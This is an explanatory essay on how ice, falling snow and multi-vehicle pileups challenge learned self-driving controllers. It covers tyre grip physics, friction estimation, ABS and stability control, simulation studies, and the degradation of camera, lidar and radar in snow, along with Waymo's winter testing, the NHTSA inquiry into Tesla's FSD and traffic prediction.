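Slowing down by 1 m/s every second is gentle braking. On dry asphalt it uses about 13% of the grip, and the tyres can still produce 99% of their maximum sideways force. On ice with a μ of 0.1, it needs slightly more grip than the tyres have, which leaves none for steering.

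If the braking force exceeds the tyre's grip, the wheel turns too slowly for the car's speed and may lock. A locked tyre slides in whatever direction the car is moving, and friction acts against that motion, so turning the front wheels no longer steers the car. Locking also reduces the braking force. Forkenbrock and colleagues imitated a badly worn wet road with a wet sealant that had a peak friction coefficient of 0.3 and a sliding coefficient of 0.1. On that surface, a car with locked wheels would need about three times the shortest possible stopping distance.

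Grip can also differ from wheel to wheel, for example where traffic has cleared a strip of asphalt on one side of a snowy lane. Braking is then stronger on the side with more grip, which turns the car towards that side. Forkenbrock and colleagues reproduced this with wet asphalt under one side of the vehicle and a wet epoxy coating under the other. When the driver braked hard with the anti-lock system off, all nine vehicles swung out of control and left their lane.

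### The same command with a different result

Suppose a model has learned from recorded driving to start braking 40 metres before a queue when the car is doing 50 km/h. Stopping in that distance requires a friction coefficient of about 0.25, so braking at that point works on dry asphalt, wet asphalt and even packed snow. On bare ice, the car reaches the back of the queue still doing about 40 km/h. If it is black ice, nothing in the camera image would make the model brake earlier.

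Some habits learned on dry roads still work on ice. A car taking a corner of 10 metres radius at 10 km/h needs a μ of only 0.08, and a model trained entirely on dry roads could probably manage that on ice. The right action changes only when a manoeuvre needs more force than the road can supply. This happens at high speed and in emergencies, so premise 2 holds for the car on the rise, even though it fails for much ordinary winter driving in town.

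### Why grip is hard to know in advance

A model could choose different commands for different surfaces if μ were one of its inputs, but ordinary cars have no sensor that measures μ directly. Normal driving reveals only a lower limit. If a car slows at a rate a without its wheels slipping much, μ is at least a/g. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² shows that μ is at least about 0.1, which is true of asphalt, packed snow and some ice. To show that the road has more grip than packed snow, the car would have to brake at more than 3.4 m/s², which passengers would notice.

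Engineers try to learn more about grip from gentle driving by measuring wheel slip, the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car, as a fraction of the car's speed. As slip increases, the force between tyre and road at first rises almost in proportion, then peaks and, on many surfaces, falls. The peak gives μ, but gentle driving covers only the first part of the curve. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) reports that, in simulation, a curve fitted to data with at most 2% slip greatly overestimated the peak. The estimate was accurate when the data extended to 8% slip, which was enough to reach the peak.

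The steepness of the first part also varies with the surface, and some methods use it to estimate μ. But Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that this measurement is noisy and that steepness doesn't always correspond to grip.

A car can also test the road on purpose. According to *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024), finding the peak grip requires extra braking or driving force, and its proposed method applies that force only when it is likely to improve the estimate. A tyre braking at its limit has no grip left for steering, so a test in an icy bend could start the slide it was meant to help prevent. The result also applies only to the road under the wheels, but the car needs an estimate for the next few hundred metres.

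Ojala compared methods of estimating μ on a simulated drive with sudden changes in grip. Eight versions of standard methods, which work while the car is moving, had average errors between 0.10 and 0.29. Ojala's own method had an average error of 0.05, but it works after the drive, on a complete recording. It uses only the moments of high slip, when the tyres are at their limit, and estimates μ statistically for the road in between. The simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply to create many such moments, and Ojala expects worse results from natural driving.

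An error of 0.1 in the estimated friction coefficient, μ, matters little on dry asphalt. But on ice, if μ is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, a car travelling at 90 km/h needs 319 metres to stop instead of the planned 159.

Cameras and other sensors can detect road conditions further ahead. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. This is useful for visible snow, but it is less obvious how it would work for clear ice on dark asphalt. The post gives no accuracy figures for the software.

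Weather data can suggest where ice is likely even when nobody can see it. *Roadway Friction Modeling*, a study published in Iowa, derived friction from roadside measurements of temperature, humidity and the depth of water or snow. It describes the model as accurate, but adds that different friction sensors agree well when friction is high and less consistently when it drops. This is a weakness because low values matter most. Weather data can also miss local conditions. Waymo (2022) pointed out that weather stations are typically at airports, that conditions can vary a lot over short distances, and that satellites and weather radar don't directly sense the air near the ground.

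The remaining source is other cars. Robert Chen of Waymo explained in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* that a vehicle that meets a slippery patch sends the location to the rest of the fleet. This could help a great deal with a bridge that freezes every night, because only the first car has to slip before the others are warned. It helps less on a road that no car in the fleet has used in the last hour, or where they all drove too gently to slip. An accurate report can also go out of date quickly. Navin and colleagues estimated that about 100 cars or 30 lorries would blow most of the grit off a bare road, and on a busy motorway that many can pass within minutes.

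### What anti-lock brakes and stability control can correct

Most cars already have two systems that respond to a loss of grip without a learned model. One of them, the anti-lock braking system, monitors the speed of each wheel. When a wheel is about to lock, the system releases some of the brake pressure on that wheel, then reapplies it, many times if necessary. This keeps the tyre near its peak grip and lets the car steer while it brakes.

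The NHTSA tests compared the nine vehicles with their anti-lock systems on and off. On the slippery sealant, anti-lock brakes shortened stops by an average of 17.6% when the vehicles were lightly loaded and 26.6% when they were fully loaded. When the left and right wheels had different grip, the driver had no trouble keeping control of all nine vehicles with the system on. Two stopped sooner with it off, but they strayed nearly 3 metres from a lane 3.7 metres wide.

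The exception was loose gravel, where anti-lock brakes lengthened stops by 27.2% on average because locked wheels dig in and push gravel ahead of them. None of these tests took place on snow or ice, but Macnabb, Ribarits and colleagues (1998) observe in *ABS Performance on Gravel Roads* that locked wheels can also slow a car much faster on snow-covered roads. So even a simple, well-proven rule can have the wrong setting for a particular surface. Allowing more slip would shorten stops on gravel but make the car harder to steer.

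If the rear of a car starts to swing round, or the front slides wide in a bend, electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to turn the car back towards the intended course. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), which made the system compulsory in the US, estimated that it would reduce single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for SUVs. A later NHTSA study found 55% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes among cars equipped with it. These figures come from human drivers on all kinds of roads, but the system could also correct some of a learned controller's mistakes.

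Neither anti-lock brakes nor stability control can increase μ, the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. In one of the NHTSA tests, the driver changed lanes while braking and put two wheels on slippery epoxy. Five vehicles went out of control on at least one run despite their anti-lock brakes. Forkenbrock and colleagues wrote that "ABS cannot create lateral force." Stability control has the same limit. At 15 m/s on ice with a μ of 0.1, the tightest curve a car can follow has a radius of about 229 metres. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car will run wide at that speed however stability control distributes the braking among the wheels.

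If a learned controller brakes too hard on ice, anti-lock brakes can keep the wheels turning. If it brakes too late or enters a bend too fast, systems like these may keep the car pointing forwards, but they cannot make up for the missing grip.

### Two experiments with learned controllers

Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, tested whether practice on ice helps when grip changes suddenly. BeamNG.tech, a detailed driving simulator, ran at about two steps per second, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. So they recorded a person driving in it for four hours on asphalt and four hours on a mixture of asphalt and ice, and used the recordings to train faster models of how the car moves. They then used those models to train controllers for 150 million steps in about seven hours. One model was a transformer that learned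 everything from the recordings. Another combined equations for the car and its tyres with a learned correction.

They then returned the controllers to BeamNG.tech without further training. Each had to follow a racing car's fastest lap around a 2.8-kilometre circuit with seven patches of ice. They measured how much of the circuit each controller completed before the car spun out, averaged over ten runs.

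Controllers trained with the physics-based model completed 40.4% of the icy circuit if they had practised only on asphalt and 83.4% if they had also practised on ice. With the transformer, practice on ice raised the result from 19.0% to 58.7%. A controller trained with the physics equations alone, without a learned correction or practice on ice, completed only 29.6% of the icy circuit, although it had steered most smoothly on the all-asphalt one.

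The controller did worse when told which surface it was on, with the physics-based result dropping from 83.4% to 28.8% and the transformer's from 58.7% to 53.5%. Gu and colleagues suggest that a controller given this information comes to rely on the training model's imperfect version of ice, while one without it has to react to how the car is moving. But the controller was told only about the current surface, so the experiment did not test whether advance warning of ice would help.

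The controllers received the car's current forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, but no record of earlier moments. A controller can apparently react to a slide from the current motion alone, provided that it gets the sideways speed separately. It may therefore not need the past motion that some models use to copy their own last action.

The gains were smaller in a second test, which used recorded turning manoeuvres and made the road icy after three seconds. This test ran the controllers only in the fast models. Practice on ice raised the success rate from 27.5% to 39.0% with the transformer, but only from 18.0% to 19.5% with the physics-based model.

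The whole study took place in simulation, and the same simulator produced the ice in training and on the test circuit. The controllers received a path to follow, so they didn't have to detect the road or decide how fast to go, and the circuit had no traffic. Following a racing line was a harsh test in one respect, since a sensible planner would slow down for ice, but otherwise the task was much easier than driving a full-size car towards a crash.

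Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, included a physical vehicle. They used reinforcement learning to train lane-keeping controllers in the CARLA simulator, with artificial snowflakes in the images and some lane markings missing. In their two new controllers, a second model interfered with the commands during training, so the first had to learn to cope with disturbances. On 50 random routes, the better of the two had a typical error of 0.23 metres from the lane centre, compared with 0.42 metres for a standard method.

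The simulated road was not very slippery. Aghdasian and colleagues set μ to 0.6 in training and 0.5 in testing, and they describe the test value as similar to ice or compacted snow. Navin and colleagues measured 0.35 on packed snow and 0.09 on ice. From 90 km/h, a car stops in about 64 metres when μ is 0.5 and about 354 metres when it is 0.09. The drop from 0.6 to 0.5 is also much smaller than the drop from asphalt to ice.

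The researchers also tested the controllers on a small robotic car, after adjusting them with some real driving data. The track was made of tatami mats with lane markings, artificial snow and patches of oil to reduce grip. They report that the better controller followed its path more steadily and recovered better from disturbances, but they give no measurements. The test shows that such a controller can run on real hardware, but it provides very little evidence of how one would perform in a 1.5-tonne car on a motorway.

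In *Aggressive Autonomous Control on Snow and Ice*, Yang and Bos (2025) tested existing software for aggressive driving with a one-fifth-scale car on dirt, snow and real ice. The car's top speed was 7.51 m/s on dirt, 48% lower on snow and 53.9% lower on ice, and it sometimes lost control. Stanford engineers have also tested a neural controller on ice.

### Practising on ice

Low grip is a familiar hazard, so a developer might argue that it is no reason to distrust a learned controller. Ice forms every winter, its mechanics are simple to describe, and engineers can produce it on a test track as often as they like. They can also vary μ in a simulator from 0.05 to 1 in small steps. Waymo says it uses closed courses to teach its system to respond to a loss of traction on ice, and a spokesperson told Westword that its tests last winter included freezing rain.

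The reply is largely right about ice alone, since in the circuit results from Gu and colleagues, a few hours of driving on simulated ice roughly doubled or tripled the distance the controllers covered. If a company's training data contain no ice, the company can add some, so premise 3 does not apply to low grip alone.

Training on a track helps less with patchy ice. A track can have ice under all four wheels or under two, but a real road may go from asphalt to packed snow to ice within a few car lengths, with a different mixture under each wheel. The controllers in the circuit test had practised on sudden changes, and many still spun before the end of the lap. Tyre wear and temperature also change how the car responds. Developers can add all of this to the training, but they then need evidence that their simulated tyres behave like real ones. Neither experiment provides that evidence for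 a full-size car.

Even with such practice, a controller that handles slides expertly may still come over the rise at 100 km/h because the road looked wet rather than icy. Developers could also train caution by rewarding a car for slowing down whenever ice is possible, so that it can always stop within the distance it can see. With 100 metres of visible road and a μ of 0.09, its maximum speed would be 48 km/h. On a damp night around freezing, the car might then drive for hours at half the speed of the surrounding traffic, mostly on asphalt with plenty of grip, while faster vehicles come up behind it. How cautious it should be depends on how likely ice is on each stretch of road, which it can't learn from skid training on a track.

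## What snow does to the sensors and the map

Even with a perfect estimate of grip, a car has to detect the wreckage before it can brake for it. Premise 2 is that an icy collision differs from the training data in ways that matter for control. In a snowstorm, one of those differences is how much the sensors detect. Most driverless cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and snow affects each differently.

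### Falling snow

A camera records the light that reaches it from the scene. Snowflakes on the way block some of that light and scatter daylight into the lens, so distant objects fade into the background. If an object has contrast C₀ with its background up close, its contrast at distance d is roughly

C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

where β is larger in thicker snow. Under a common definition of visibility (the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value), β is about 3 divided by the visibility. Suppose visibility in the snow scene is 200 metres. At 100 metres, objects keep about 22% of their contrast. A dark car that starts at 0.9 still has 0.2, which is easy to pick out. A white trailer against a white bank may start at only 0.1, and the remaining 0.02 is hard to tell from noise in the image.

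Glare from low sun on snow can wash out parts of the camera image. At night, the headlights light up the nearest flakes, so less light reaches anything beyond them. Slush or ice on the camera's cover blurs or blocks the image even when the air is clear.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. It supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't matter, though direct sun adds some noise. But the pulse has to cross the snow twice, and the echo also weakens with the square of the distance. Take a lidar that can just detect a certain dark car at 200 metres in clear air. In snow, its range r for the same car satisfies

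r · e^(βr) = 200

With visibility of 200 metres, r is about 70 metres. This lidar would detect a dark car in the wreckage 30 metres after the driver could first have seen it from the rise, a delay of more than a second at 100 km/h. The calculation is simplified, and many lidars record several echoes per pulse, so one flake does not necessarily hide the car behind it.

Snowflakes also reflect lidar pulses. In scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, falling snow made up 9% of the lidar points on average and 28% in the worst scan (Yang and Bos, 2026, *Beyond the Snowflakes*). Spray from a lorry's wheels can be dense enough to look like a solid object. Ice on the lidar's housing weakens or blocks the outgoing pulses.

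Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the echo and speed from its change in frequency. Car radars mostly use waves about 4 millimetres long, which dry snow hardly weakens and which glare and darkness don't affect. This makes radar the most useful of the three sensors in a blizzard, as long as its cover is clear. Wet snow or slush on the cover strongly absorbs the waves.

Radar's main weakness is a lack of detail. The research car in *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) carries a radar with an angular resolution of 0.9°, or about 1.6 metres at a distance of 100 metres. At that resolution, a person standing beside a crashed car could appear as part of the car. Bridges, signs and guard rails also return strong echoes, so engineers have often programmed cars to discount stationary echoes to keep them from braking for a bridge. This is a problem in a pileup,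 where most of the dangerous objects are stationary.

### Removing snow from a lidar scan

Engineers can try to remove snowflakes from the sensor data before the perception software looks for objects. Yang and Bos used a two-stage filter. One stage removes points that have too few close neighbours, as flakes usually do, and the other removes points with a weak echo.

Some real obstacles also return only a few weak points. The lidar in the Michigan scans has beams about 0.17° apart horizontally and 0.52° apart vertically. At 100 metres, its points are about 0.3 metres apart horizontally and 0.9 metres apart vertically, so a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about three points, which will be dim if the person is wearing a dark coat. A filter strict enough to remove every clump of snowflakes may also remove the person. A looser filter leaves false objects in the scan, and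 a car that brakes hard for one on an icy motorway may cause a crash. Filters can use a looser test for more distant points, but they then keep more of the distant snow.

Another option is to leave the snow in the data and train a neural network to ignore it. On the Michigan data, filtering improved the average detection score by 6.72%. On CADC, a Canadian dataset with fewer snow points, it made almost no difference. Yang and Bos conclude that networks can cope with moderate snow but need a filter in the heaviest. But the tests differed in more than the amount of snow. The networks tested on the Michigan data had trained only in clear weather, while those tested on CADC had also trained on other scans from that dataset. The CADC lidar also had half as many beams. Both tests measured only the detection of cars, so they don't show how often a filter removes a person from the scan.

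### Detection in real snow

For years, researchers had few public recordings of winter driving. CADC (2021) supplied 7,000 lidar frames from Canadian winters. According to *PhyMo* (2026), Boreas (2023) contains camera, lidar and radar recordings from 44 drives near Toronto, made over a year on repeated routes in sun, rain and snow. SemanticSTF (2023) labels the individual points of lidar scans from fog, rain and snow, so researchers can test segmentation, which assigns every point to a class such as road, car or person.

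Measured losses in real snow vary widely. Yang and Bos cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues that found drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection in heavy snow. But that study combined recordings from four datasets with different lidars, so differences between the lidars may explain some of the drop.

Yang and Bos analysed their two datasets separately, sorting the scans by the amount of falling snow and running five detection networks on them. They scored the networks by average precision, which is higher when a network finds the real cars and lower when it reports cars that aren't there. Surprisingly, average precision rose in both datasets as the snow got heavier.

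Detection improved because each car returned more lidar points in scans with heavier snow (the correlation was 0.82 in the Michigan data and 0.73 in CADC), and the number of points was the main factor in whether a network found the car. Falling snow did not cause the improvement, since the trend remained after filtering. A layer of snow makes a car slightly bigger. It also replaces shiny paint, which reflects much of a slanting laser pulse away from the sensor, with a rough white surface that scatters some of it back. Yang and Bos report that a separate controlled study of clean and snow-covered cars confirmed both effects.

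This is good evidence that snowfall alone doesn't have to ruin lidar's detection of cars, but it compares lighter snow with heavier snow, so it doesn't show that detection is better in snow than in clear weather. People can label only the cars they find in the recordings, so a car that the snow hid completely may never have counted as a miss. Yang and Bos leave pedestrians for future work, and any benefit from a coating of snow may not extend to someone who has just got out of a car.

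Simulated snow affects detection differently from real snow. In the simulations that Yang and Bos review, detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases, because the simulators add flakes to the air but no snow to the cars. A developer who relies on such a simulator may prepare a network for falling snow rather than for snow-covered cars.

### When the lanes disappear

Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs. Ploughs push it into banks that narrow the road, and traffic wears tracks that may not follow the lanes underneath. On a two-lane road 7 metres wide, a bank of 1 metre on each side leaves 5 metres. Drivers then share the middle and pull over to let each other pass, instead of keeping to the marked lanes.

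*SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) measures how snow affects lane detection, using 80,000 simulated frames of rural German roads. Of these, 20,000 show summer and the rest show three depths of snow, the deepest of which covers the asphalt and markings completely. The paper compares networks that detect lanes directly with a method that finds the marker posts beside the road and calculates the lanes from them. The calculation works because German standards place the posts half a metre outside the edge line and set the lane width at 3.5 metres.

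| Method (simulated roads) | Trained and tested in summer | Trained in summer, tested in deep snow | Trained in snow, tested in deep snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lane detection, accuracy in the image | 92% | 4% | 75% |
| Direct lane detection, accuracy in 3D | 94% | 0% | 28% |
| Posts detected by camera, accuracy in 3D | 58% | 0% | 73% |
| Posts detected by lidar, accuracy in 3D | 53% | 68% | 67% |

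Training on snow restored most of the direct method's accuracy in the image but much less of its accuracy in three dimensions, which a car needs for steering. A separate lane safety score recovered completely, so how much the remaining errors matter depends on the measure. Detecting posts by camera required training on snow, but detecting them by lidar did not, probably because snow changes a post's colour more than its shape. These results come from a simulator, and snowbanks can hide real posts. The method also needs roads with standard posts, and it calculates where the lanes are, which may not be where people are driving.

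Many driverless cars also carry a detailed stored map. The software finds the car's position by matching the current lidar scan to the map, then looks up the lanes. A map could be very helpful in snow because it contains the markings that the snow hides, but the matching needs features that haven't changed. If a snowbank extends half a metre into the road from the kerb and the software mistakes its edge for the kerb, it may place the car half a metre from its true position. A car 2 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.75 metres to spare on each side.

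Buildings and bridges are more reliable landmarks than snowbanks, but a rural motorway may have few of them. Satellite positioning doesn't require the car to see landmarks. The reference system on the Boreas Road Trip car combines it with motion sensors and, after processing, is accurate to a few centimetres in good conditions. A car can use a position that accurate to find the painted lane on its map, but it still needs another way to determine whether the plough cleared that lane.

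Lisus and colleagues recorded 60 drives for testing these methods. The drives follow nine routes, each recorded several times, so researchers can compare the same streets at different times. Many leading methods for tracking a car's position did much worse on these routes than on easier ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of snow, because snow or snowbanks are listed among the difficulties for only two of the routes.

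A car that cannot match its surroundings to the map can estimate its position for a while by counting wheel turns and measuring rotation with a gyroscope. In *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), such a method beat more complex radar-based ones on 13 Boreas drives, in weather from bright sun to heavy snowfall. The paper links the method's errors to the greater likelihood of wheel slip on snow-covered roads, although no significant slip occurred on these drives. On ice, a locked wheel registers no movement while the car slides. This backup is therefore likely to fail in the same weather that hides the map's features.

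### Why sensors fail together

Engineers fit cars with several kinds of sensor so that one can detect what another misses. If the sensors failed independently, the chance that all would miss an object would be the product of their separate failure rates. A snowstorm breaks this assumption because it makes every sensor worse at once.

The following rates are invented. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in snowstorms, and that camera, lidar and radar each miss a stopped vehicle 0.5% of the time in ordinary weather and 50% of the time in a storm. Averaged over all driving, each sensor misses about 1% of stopped vehicles. If the sensors failed independently, all three would miss the same vehicle about once in a million cases (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

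The correct calculation multiplies the rates separately for each kind of weather and then averages:

0.99 × 0.005³ + 0.01 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.00125

That is one case in 800, more than a thousand times the first answer. Nearly all of the risk comes from the storms, where all three sensors miss one stopped vehicle in eight. That one-in-eight figure still assumes that the sensors fail independently within a storm. If a single burst of slush from a lorry covers all of them, it could approach one in two.

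A sensor that works differently from the others helps a lot here. If radar misses only 5% of stopped vehicles in a storm, the overall miss rate falls from one in 800 to one in 8,000. But the software also has to act on a radar detection when the camera and lidar detect nothing. Requiring two sensors to detect the vehicle would eliminate most of this benefit.

The invented figures show why a developer needs to measure how often failures happen together during storms, which can't be worked out from the average failure rates of separate sensors. They don't measure how safe any real car is. A full count would also include grip, because snow increases the car's stopping distance as well as reducing the sensors' range.

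### Waymo's heated sensors

Waymo's cars use all three kinds of sensor, which the company describes as complementary in bad weather. In its post on winter driving, Waymo says an automated cleaning system with heating elements keeps the sensors clear, so the car doesn't have to pull over. This addresses ice and slush on the housing, perhaps the most practical of the problems above, since even an excellent network can't use images from a blocked camera. Waymo combines these sensors with software that recognises snow and ice on the road.

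Waymo has tested in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. When it announced its arrival in Minneapolis, Waymo (2025) said it was still validating the system that would "sustain fully autonomous operations in snow and ice". By October 2025 it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles it cited in the same post. This percentage somewhat understates its preparation for snow, because the company chose snowy roads deliberately and also tests in simulation and on closed courses.

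All of this is Waymo's own account. Its winter posts don't report how far away the sensors detect a stopped car or a person in heavy snow, how often a sensor becomes blocked despite the heating, how accurately the car locates itself between snowbanks, or how often test drivers had to take over in snow. The design makes good sense, but outsiders can't tell from these posts how well it works.

### Tesla's cameras and the federal investigation

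Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone and requires a person to supervise it. The company began removing radar in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software must choose which one to use when their readings conflict. People also drive in snow mainly by sight. Conflicting readings are a real problem, as the difficulty with stationary radar echoes shows, but a car without radar lacks the one sensor that might still detect another car through thick snow.

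The US regulator, NHTSA, began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. When it closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In those it reviewed, the system didn't detect that conditions had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

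On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. In its opening notice, the agency estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are involved and adds six recent incidents for study. The upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics.

NHTSA asked more pointed questions in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asked why Tesla had changed a warning about degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and whether a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" was accurate.

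NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for eight of its answers, including the one about the radar document, to 23 September. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis.

The investigation is only indirect evidence about snow, because the conditions NHTSA names are glare, fog, dust and, in one question, smoke. Nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, or show that these cars do worse in poor visibility than human-driven cars or cars with more sensors. But fog and dust weaken a camera image much as falling snow does, so a similar failure in a snowstorm is plausible.

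Tesla's main technical answer is "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare. If this means working from the camera's raw readings, it may well recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover light from a trailer if snow scatters that light before it reaches the lens.

### What hardware and data can fix

*Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) cites experts who say that Waymo's problems with snow are not insurmountable but will take more training data and time. That seems right for many of the problems. Heating and cleaning can keep the sensor housings clear. Training on snow can teach a network what a white car or a half-buried post looks like, and the simulated lane results suggest the gains can be large. A fleet that drives the same streets every day can update its map as the snowbanks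 grow. The change in how things look in snow is therefore a weak basis for premise 2, at least in ordinary snowfall and for a company that has done this work.

More training data helps much less when the information never reaches the sensors. A network can learn to slow the car before a rise because traffic often stops beyond it, but it can't learn from past storms whether a white trailer is there now. If visibility drops to 20 metres, the lidar in the earlier example detects the dark car at about 17 metres. To stop in that distance on ice with a μ of 0.09, the self-driving car must be travelling at less than 20 km/h.

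Better radar is the most promising way to extend that range. Finer resolution would help radar distinguish a person from a car and a crashed lorry from a bridge. Until developers show that radar can do this reliably through heavy snow, premise 2 holds for the worst of the storm, and the car has to slow down for obstacles that its sensors can't yet detect.

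## How multi-car collisions break the car's predictions

A car that slows down for ice and detects the wreckage in time still has to predict what everyone else on the road will do. This is usually fairly easy because drivers keep to their lanes, brake gradually and avoid each other, but many drivers can't do any of these things on an icy road full of crashed vehicles.

### A hundred vehicles on Interstate 196

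On the morning of 19 January 2026, more than 100 vehicles hit each other or slid off Interstate 196 near Grand Rapids, Michigan (Newsday, 2026). WSOC-TV's *100-vehicle pileup shuts down Michigan interstate* (2026) reports that 30 to 40 of them were lorries and several had jack-knifed. The local sheriff's office told FOX Weather that nine to twelve people were injured and that it knew of no deaths.

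The Washington Times (2026) quotes a motorist, Lauren Stansberry, whose car ran into vehicles that had stopped in the middle of the road. Another vehicle then slammed into her car's side, and her car hit someone else. Pedro Mata Jr. told reporters that he could barely see the cars ahead at 32 to 40 km/h. He stopped his pickup safely, then drove into the median so that nobody would hit him from behind.

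FOX Weather reported that visibility fell to a quarter of a mile, or about 400 metres. A driver who can see that far can stop in time on packed snow even from 90 km/h, so the reported visibility doesn't explain the pileup by itself. Mata's account suggests that blowing snow had made visibility much worse where he was.

A pileup grows because each crash leaves an obstacle for the next driver, often a little closer to the approaching traffic. If a vehicle arrives every four seconds in each of two lanes and nobody gets a warning, thirty vehicles reach the wreckage in the first minute. The pileup can grow even if only some of them are going too fast, because a lorry that jack-knifes across both lanes also blocks the careful drivers who were about to pass on the open side.

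Drivers slow down in snow, but often not enough. The US Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* reports that average motorway speed falls by 5% to 40% in heavy snow. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, traffic that slows by 40% still needs 44% more distance to stop than it did at full speed on dry asphalt, and traffic that slows by only 5% needs 3.6 times the dry-asphalt distance.

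Crashes in winter weather are common. NHTSA's *Winter Weather Driving Tips* estimates that US police recorded 101,390 crashes during snow or sleet in 2023, including 22,293 with injuries. A further count lists 320 fatal crashes. FHWA's averages for 2019 to 2023 are 407 people killed and 34,206 injured each year during snow, sleet, hail and freezing rain. (FHWA also gives 219,942 crashes a year in such weather, but this is probably a mistake. Subtracting the other kinds of bad weather from its own total leaves about 132,000.)

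These figures leave out crashes on roads that are still icy after the snow has stopped. An older FHWA page gives over 1,300 deaths a year on snowy, slushy or icy roads, compared with nearly 900 during snowfall or sleet. Michigan had 30,786 crashes on such roads in the winter of 2022–23, 59 of them fatal, according to the State of Michigan's *Winter Driving*. None of these sources counts pileups separately, so they don't show how rare crashes like the one on Interstate 196 are.

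### How much room the car ahead needs to leave

Two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on packed snow with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.2. The rear car is self-driving and reacts in half a second. If the driver ahead brakes as hard as possible, the self-driving car covers 12.5 metres before its own brakes take effect. Each car needs 159 metres to stop once it starts braking, so a gap of 12.5 metres is just enough to avoid a collision.

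Now suppose the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead instead of braking over 159 metres. The gap then has to cover the self-driving car's whole stopping distance, which is 12.5 + 159, or about 172 metres.

| μ | Gap needed at 25 m/s if the car ahead brakes equally hard | Gap needed at 25 m/s if the car ahead stops dead | Highest speed for stopping within 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 m | 52 m | 27 m/s (97 km/h) |
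| 0.35 | 12.5 m | 104 m | 19 m/s (67 km/h) |
| 0.2 | 12.5 m | 172 m | 14 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 0.1 | 12.5 m | 331 m | 10 m/s (37 km/h) |

If two cars brake equally hard, the surface doesn't affect the gap between them, so following closely usually doesn't cause a crash, even on snow. But if the car ahead hits something, it can stop far more abruptly than it could by braking, while the car behind still needs its full braking distance, which is much longer on snow.

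The self-driving car needs the longest gap, 172 metres, if the car ahead stops dead. If the car ahead instead hits a stationary car of the same weight and the two slide on together at half its speed for about 40 metres, the self-driving car needs a gap of 132 metres.

The last column of the table applies when blowing snow limits visibility to 60 metres and a wreck lies at that distance. A car doing 25 m/s on a surface with a μ of 0.2 would hit the wreck at about 75 km/h. To stop in time, it has to be travelling at no more than 14 m/s already. Another car can also hide the wreck. If the driver ahead steers round it at the last moment, a car following at 60 metres has little more than 60 metres left when the wreck comes into view.

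In Consumer Reports' *How to Protect Yourself in a Multicar Pileup*, William Van Tassel of the motoring organisation AAA recommends a gap of at least three seconds in normal weather and perhaps eight to ten in very dangerous conditions. At 25 m/s, three seconds is only 75 metres, while eight seconds is 200 metres, which would be enough even in the worst case on this snow. If the drivers in the training data usually left two or three seconds, a model trained to imitate them will probably do the same. Those gaps will have been enough in nearly all of the recordings, because the car ahead almost never stopped dead.

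### What prediction models learn from orderly traffic

Engineers can train a prediction model on recorded traffic without anyone labelling the right answers. They cut a recording at some moment and give the model the recent positions and speeds of everyone nearby, usually with a map. The model forecasts the next few seconds, and the rest of the recording shows where everyone went.

A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so the model usually produces several possible paths for each road user, with a probability pₖ for each. A common measure of its error is

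−log Σ pₖ fₖ(y)

Here y is the path the road user took, and fₖ(y) is larger when the k-th forecast is closer to that path. The error is small if the model gave a high probability to a path near the real one.

This kind of training rewards a model for using any pattern that holds in the recordings. In normal traffic, vehicles move in the direction they are pointing and follow their lanes, and people mostly walk on pavements and crossings. When two road users' paths cross, at least one nearly always slows down to avoid a collision. A model can predict normal traffic very well by relying on these patterns, but none of them hold in a pileup.

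A car that enters a bend of 200 metres radius at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² to stay in its lane, which almost every car in the recordings could manage. On ice with a μ of 0.1, the road can supply only about 1 m/s². After three seconds the car is about 4.6 metres outside the expected path, more than the width of a lane.

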